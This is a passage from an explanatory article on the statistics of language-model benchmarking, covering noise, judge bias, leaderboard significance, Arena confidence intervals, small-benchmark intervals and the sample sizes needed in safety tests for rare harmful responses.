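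Heineman and colleagues then divided the spread of scores across models by this checkpoint noise. The ratio predicted fairly well how often a benchmark ranked pairs of small models in the same order as their larger versions (R² of 0.63). Averaging the last few checkpoints raised that agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 tasks. Scoring the probability a model gives the correct answer, instead of counting right answers, improved the ratio on most benchmarks. On MBPP, a programming test, the ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8. Both remedies are most useful to developers choosing between training methods.

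Wang objects to using seed variance as the standard for whether a difference is real. Some seeds make training fail, and the resulting models really are worse. When Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their seed, Natural Questions gave more significant differences than chance would, and HellaSwag gave fewer. Seed variance also leaves out data noise, because every model answers the same questions, so it is a poor standard for comparing finished models. A claim about a training method, though, has to allow for both seed variance and data noise. The Natural Questions result is a reason to train with several seeds before making such a claim, since one lucky seed can produce a model that really is better.

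### Choosing informative questions

Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams for people, is a way to get more information from fewer questions. It extends the mixed model's equation by giving each question a second property, discrimination, which is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) explains that a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the model's ability, particularly if its discrimination is high. *tinyBenchmarks* (2024) used the theory to choose 100 questions from each of several large benchmarks to stand in for the full set.

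Madaan and colleagues tested these subsets and found that averaging a model's results on the 100 questions overestimated its ARC-Challenge score by more than six points. Correcting the average with the fitted model reduced the error to less than three points. Both methods were much worse at comparing models. On HellaSwag, the standard deviation between seeds rose from 0.21 points to more than 2, about what 100 randomly chosen questions would be expected to give. Among 70 models, the subsets reversed the order of up to 12% of pairs, and reversals were more common among the better models.

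One reason is that questions that separate weak models often fail to separate strong ones, so a selection based on past models becomes outdated. Wang adds that when prediction noise is high, a small set of questions cannot provide a reliable signal, however carefully chosen. Small subsets can approximate a model's score with little computation, but they are poor at ranking close competitors.

### Wrong labels and biased judges

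All the methods so far assume that the scoring is correct. Suppose 2% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong. A model that gets 99% of the other questions right and never matches the incorrect reference answers will score 97%. So will a model that gets 98% of the others right but matches half of the incorrect answers, perhaps because it learned the same misconceptions. Adding more questions from the same annotators would leave the two models tied.

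Noisy results may help to find bad labels, though the evidence is thin. MMLU tests knowledge in 57 subjects, and an earlier review found 20 with errors in at least 5% of their questions. Heineman and colleagues found that ten of those 20 were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest signal-to-noise ratio; chance alone would give about seven.

Automatic judges, language models that grade other models' answers, introduce a similar problem. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a judge by two numbers: its sensitivity, the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its specificity, the probability that it rejects an incorrect one. The expected score is:

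(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true accuracy + (1 − specificity)

If a grader accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, a model that is right half the time scores 60%, and a model that is right 90% of the time scores 84%. The measured gap is 24 points, while the real gap is 40.

Solving the equation for the true accuracy corrects the bias. However, the judge's sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from answers that people have also graded, and those estimates have errors. If this judge gives a raw score of 70%, the formulas imply that it takes roughly 540 human grades to get a 95% interval ten points wide, however many questions the judge has graded.

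A judge that treats two models differently is worse, because it can create a gap where none exists. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of right answers from both. If it also accepts 30% of the first model's wrong answers but 40% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer answers, the models score 78% and 80%. This false gap would be statistically significant about a third of the time in a paired test on 1,000 questions, and almost always in one on 10,000.

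In simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that an automatic judge's high agreement with people offers little protection against false positives, although researchers often cite it to defend the judge. For many measures of agreement on numerical ratings, the risk of a false positive was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo recommends having people grade a random sample of the answers, using their grades to estimate the judge's bias, and including the uncertainty of that estimate in the significance test.

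## Can today's benchmarks and leaderboards tell models apart?

Readers can judge a gap between two models only if they know how large the test was and how uncertain the scores are. Many papers don't report this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror and colleagues, 2018) surveyed papers from 2017. At ACL, a leading NLP conference, 63 of 180 experimental papers (35%) reported a significance test, as did 18 of 33 in the journal TACL. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

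These figures don't show a decline, because the 2017 survey covered experimental papers of all kinds. Still, 16% is low for papers meant to provide a measuring instrument. Bean and colleagues also found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks chose any of their questions by random sampling. The usual standard error assumes a random sample, so for most benchmarks it is unclear what larger population an interval applies to.

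Developers vary in how much statistical detail they report. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gave 95% confidence intervals, which extended about 7 points to each side on HumanEval. Wang points out that these intervals ignore pairing and are a simple function of the accuracy, so readers could calculate them themselves. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) found only one safety result reported with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials.

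That result, from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, also shows why it matters whether harm is counted per prompt or per response. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts, which implies a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts. Users would want to know the rate per response, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640 that Anthropic sampled, five per prompt.

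### Two public leaderboards

In a workshop paper from May 2026, Kotawala checked whether gaps on two leaderboards for openly available models met the 80% power standard. For the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kotawala compared each pair of five models from around 2024 on four benchmarks, and 11 of the 40 gaps fell short. These were all seven gaps of two points or less and four of the ten gaps between two and five points; every larger gap met the standard. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 questions, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models in the top ten fell short.

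This standard (2.8 standard errors) is stricter than significance (1.96), so when a gap only just reaches significance, the test has about half the questions needed to meet the standard. One of the 11 pairs is borderline significant. The two models differed by 0.46 points on HellaSwag's 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 on the approximate McNemar test and 0.054 on the exact one. Of the four MMLU-Pro gaps that fell short of the standard, the largest is 0.86 points, or about 2.7 standard errors, which is clearly significant. The other three are 0.22 points or less, and none is significant.

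Statisticians have long objected that power computed from an observed gap adds nothing to the p-value, because each can be calculated from the other. Kotawala concedes this for a single pair, but uses the calculation to estimate how large a benchmark must be to detect gaps of the size seen on leaderboards. That is a reasonable use, but the estimate is noisy because it depends on the observed gap. When Kotawala resampled the questions, only four of the seven closest pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard stayed below the standard in at least 95% of the resamples. The minimum detectable effect avoids this problem because it does not depend on the observed gap. For the models in eighth and ninth place on MMLU-Pro, it is about 0.9 points.

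The MMLU-Pro count rises from 4 to 6 of 9 when Kotawala treats the 14 subjects as clusters. The models in fourth and fifth place differ by 6.6 points, which 432 questions would be enough to detect if they were independent. But a few subjects account for most of that gap, so detecting it takes 13,621 questions under the clustered calculation.

The correction suits a claim about subjects that MMLU-Pro does not cover, but not one about the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, for which 4 of 9 is the better figure. Qiu demonstrated the difference on MATH500. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when each simulated test took its problems from only 12 of the 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, and 99% of the time when the mix stayed fixed.

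### Comparing many models at once

Each comparison on a leaderboard adds another chance of finding a difference that isn't real. Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and their errors were independent, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce at least one significant difference about 63% of the time.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For Kotawala's 40 pairs, it raises the threshold for significance from 1.96 to 3.23 standard errors. This roughly doubles the number of questions needed for 80% power, so 14 pairs have too few questions instead of 11. Dror and colleagues found such corrections in only 3 of 110 ACL papers that used several datasets.

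Correcting for multiple comparisons can change which gaps in a ranking are significant. In *evalci*, a paper describing a software library for such tests, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models from Meta's Llama 3 report. Three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were significant before correcting for all 36 pairs but not after. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points on 14,042 questions.

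However, Chandrahas had only total scores, so he could not use a paired test. If pairing halved the variance, as Wang's rule suggests, all three gaps would probably remain significant after the correction. Publishing question-level results would take almost no effort and would let researchers check this.

### Arena's intervals

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by human votes. A user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site estimates a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry model, which in its basic form assumes that

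ln(probability that A wins / probability that B wins) = score of A − score of B

The published scores use a different scale. LMArena's open-source ranking code calculates each score's 95% confidence interval with a formula instead of the bootstrap, which earlier code used. It also reweights the data to treat models with fewer votes fairly.

Arena now shows a raw rank and a rank spread for each model. The raw rank is the model's position by score, with no ties. The rank spread is the range of positions consistent with the models' score intervals. Suppose three models score 1500, 1492 and 1480, each plus or minus 5 points. The top two intervals overlap, so both models have a rank spread of 1 to 2, while the third model is clearly third.

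For a single pair of models, this rule is stricter than a test at the 5% level. If two scores are independent and equally precise, their intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 2.77 standard errors of the difference, which corresponds to a significance level of about 0.6%. The stricter threshold partly offsets the added risk of false positives from comparing many pairs. Among ten equally good models, at least one pair of intervals would separate by chance about 15% of the time, while uncorrected 5% tests would find at least one false difference about 63% of the time. But Arena doesn't mention any adjustment for the number of models in its description of the method, and among 100 equally good models at least one false separation would be almost certain.

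Reporting one interval per model also loses information about particular pairs. Wang describes two similar models that both differ greatly from the rest. A direct comparison between them could be quite precise, but their intervals also include noise from comparisons with the other models.

The intervals account only for chance variation in votes, not for bias in how scores reach the leaderboard. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that a few developers could test several private variants of a model on Arena and publish only the best result, and that one developer tested 27. If all 27 were equally good, the highest score would on average be about two standard errors too high.

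Arena replied that the analysis significantly overstated the effect and that identical models submitted twice get scores within a reasonable confidence interval of each other. Picking the highest of several scores still biases the result upward, even if they all fall within that interval. New votes collected after the selection would reduce this bias.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that removing a very small fraction of votes can change the order of the top models. They looked for the votes whose removal would change the ranking most, so the result shows how close the top models are but doesn't measure how much the ranking would vary by chance.

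More votes narrow the intervals but can bring new biases. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that the site turned 10% of ordinary chat sessions into comparisons between two models and began counting votes from them in May 2026. Users in these sessions favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry model. The new votes also come from longer and harder prompts, with more coding, so scores can shift even when the models stay the same.

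### Small benchmarks

The usual formula for a confidence interval relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate for small tests. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. If it answers 18 correctly, the interval runs from 77% to an impossible 103%.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova used simulations to check how often different types of 95% interval contain a model's true accuracy. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

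They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. For s correct answers out of n, the 95% Wilson interval is:

(s + 1.92)/(n + 3.84) ± 1.96 × √(s(n − s)/n + 0.96)/(n + 3.84)

The Wilson interval is 84% to 100% for 20 correct answers out of 20, and 70% to 97% for 18 out of 20. The Bayesian interval assumes that every accuracy is equally likely before the test, then takes the middle 95% of the distribution updated on the results. For s correct answers out of n, this is a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and n − s + 1. For 20 out of 20, the two intervals are almost identical.

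The Bayesian intervals had an advantage in these simulations because the true accuracies came from the same even distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues found that, with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the usual ones. Researchers don't agree on how many questions the usual formula needs. Wang considers it adequate above 100, while Bowyer and colleagues advise against it below a few hundred and decline to name an exact limit. At 100 questions, the usual interval would need to be only about a tenth wider to have true 95% coverage.

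*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for even smaller tests, with fewer than 20 data points. It fits one hierarchical model to several related tests, so a low score on one reasoning test also lowers the estimate for another. This makes estimates more stable, provided the tests measure related abilities.

Better intervals describe the uncertainty correctly but do not increase power. The table uses Wang's rule to estimate the minimum detectable effect for two models that each attempt every task once. AIME is an American mathematics competition, FrontierMath contains problems written with expert mathematicians, MLE-bench consists of machine-learning competitions, and Terminal-Bench tests agents that work through a command line. The figures for the smallest tests are rough because they rely on the normal approximation.

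| Benchmark | Tasks | Minimum detectable effect at 50% accuracy (points) | At 80% accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (one paper) | 15 | 36 | 29 |
| MLE-bench | 75 | 16 | 13 |
| Terminal-Bench | under 100 | over 14 | over 11 |
| FrontierMath | about 300 | 8 | 6 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 6 | 5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

Repeated attempts would lower these figures, but Luettgau and colleagues note that a single task on some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars. Evaluators who repeat runs may also be tempted to report only the noise between runs. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench for publishing intervals that reflect variation between runs on the same tasks but leave out data noise, which makes them too narrow for a claim about command-line work in general.

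Developers who test many versions of an agent may use only part of a benchmark. In Qiu's analysis of 129 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, scores on 40 randomly chosen tasks had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. By Wang's rule, two systems would have to differ by about 20 points for a 40-task comparison to have 80% power. Taking the 40 tasks from only two code repositories raised the standard deviation to 9.0 points, about the same as for 26 random tasks.

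### Harder questions instead of more

The newest benchmarks are mostly small and hard, which is one of the two routes Bowman and Dahl proposed. Their example of two models scoring 98% and 98.1% can be used to estimate how much difficulty helps. Under Wang's rule, separating these models takes about 154,000 questions. If both models always answer the same 95% of the questions correctly, they score 60% and 62% on the rest, and a test made only of those harder questions needs about 7,700 to separate them. That is a twentieth of the original number, but the larger test contained the same number of hard questions, so the benchmark's makers avoid only the work of writing the easy ones.

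A hard test can be much smaller only if it widens the gap between the models' scores. Detecting a five-point gap between models that score near 50% takes about 800 questions. Detecting a one-point gap between such models takes nearly 20,000, more than the 12,600 needed for the same gap at 80%, because results vary most when a model is right half the time.

Wang considers the extreme case of a test with a single important open problem. If a model solved it, nobody would object to the sample size, since success was very unlikely beforehand and guessing could not explain it. But models usually fail, which provides almost no information. Once models solve some problems on a hard test and fail others, comparing them requires the same sample sizes as on any other test.

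Wang suggests getting more information from each problem. An agent may work for hours on a task, but the benchmark records only whether it passed. Human interviewers learn a lot from a few hard problems because they watch how the candidate solves them. If benchmarks keep getting smaller and harder, they would need to record more than pass or fail.

### Safety tests for rare failures

Safety tests often look for rare behaviour. Suppose one model responds harmfully to 1% of prompts and another to 0.5%. Kaur, who works at a security firm, calculates that detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 4,670 prompts per model in a two-sided, unpaired test. AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests, have 520 and 400 prompts, and had about 23% and 19% power in Kaur's simulations.

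Giving both models the same prompts would reduce the number of prompts needed, but AdvBench would still be too small. In the most favourable case, the safer model fails only on prompts where the other model fails too, so the models disagree on 0.5% of prompts. The sample-size formula then gives about 1,570 prompts, three times the size of AdvBench.

It is easier to put an upper limit on one model's failure rate. If a model gives no harmful response to n independent prompts, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. For a model that gives no harmful responses on AdvBench, that limit is 0.57%, although AdvBench can't reliably tell a model that fails on 1% of prompts from one that fails on 0.5%. With no harmful responses, ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 prompts, 0.1% takes about 3,000, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

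These limits apply only to prompts like those in the test, and they assume the prompts are independent. But test makers often write many variants of one request. With 25 variants of each request and a ρ of 0.1, Kaur estimates that a test contains only about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts, which would make AdvBench equivalent to roughly 150 independent prompts.

When failures are very rare, evaluators can use a test that better separates unsafe models from acceptable ones instead of a larger test. Kaur describes a hypothetical expert campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the campaign doesn't break the model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. Equally strong evidence from fixed prompts would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure, if the unsafe model failed on 0.1% of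 prompts and the acceptable one on 0.05%. But evaluators have to know both of the campaign's success rates, and to measure them they must try it on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. The whole campaign also counts as one trial, however many prompts the expert sends, because each prompt depends on the model's earlier answers.
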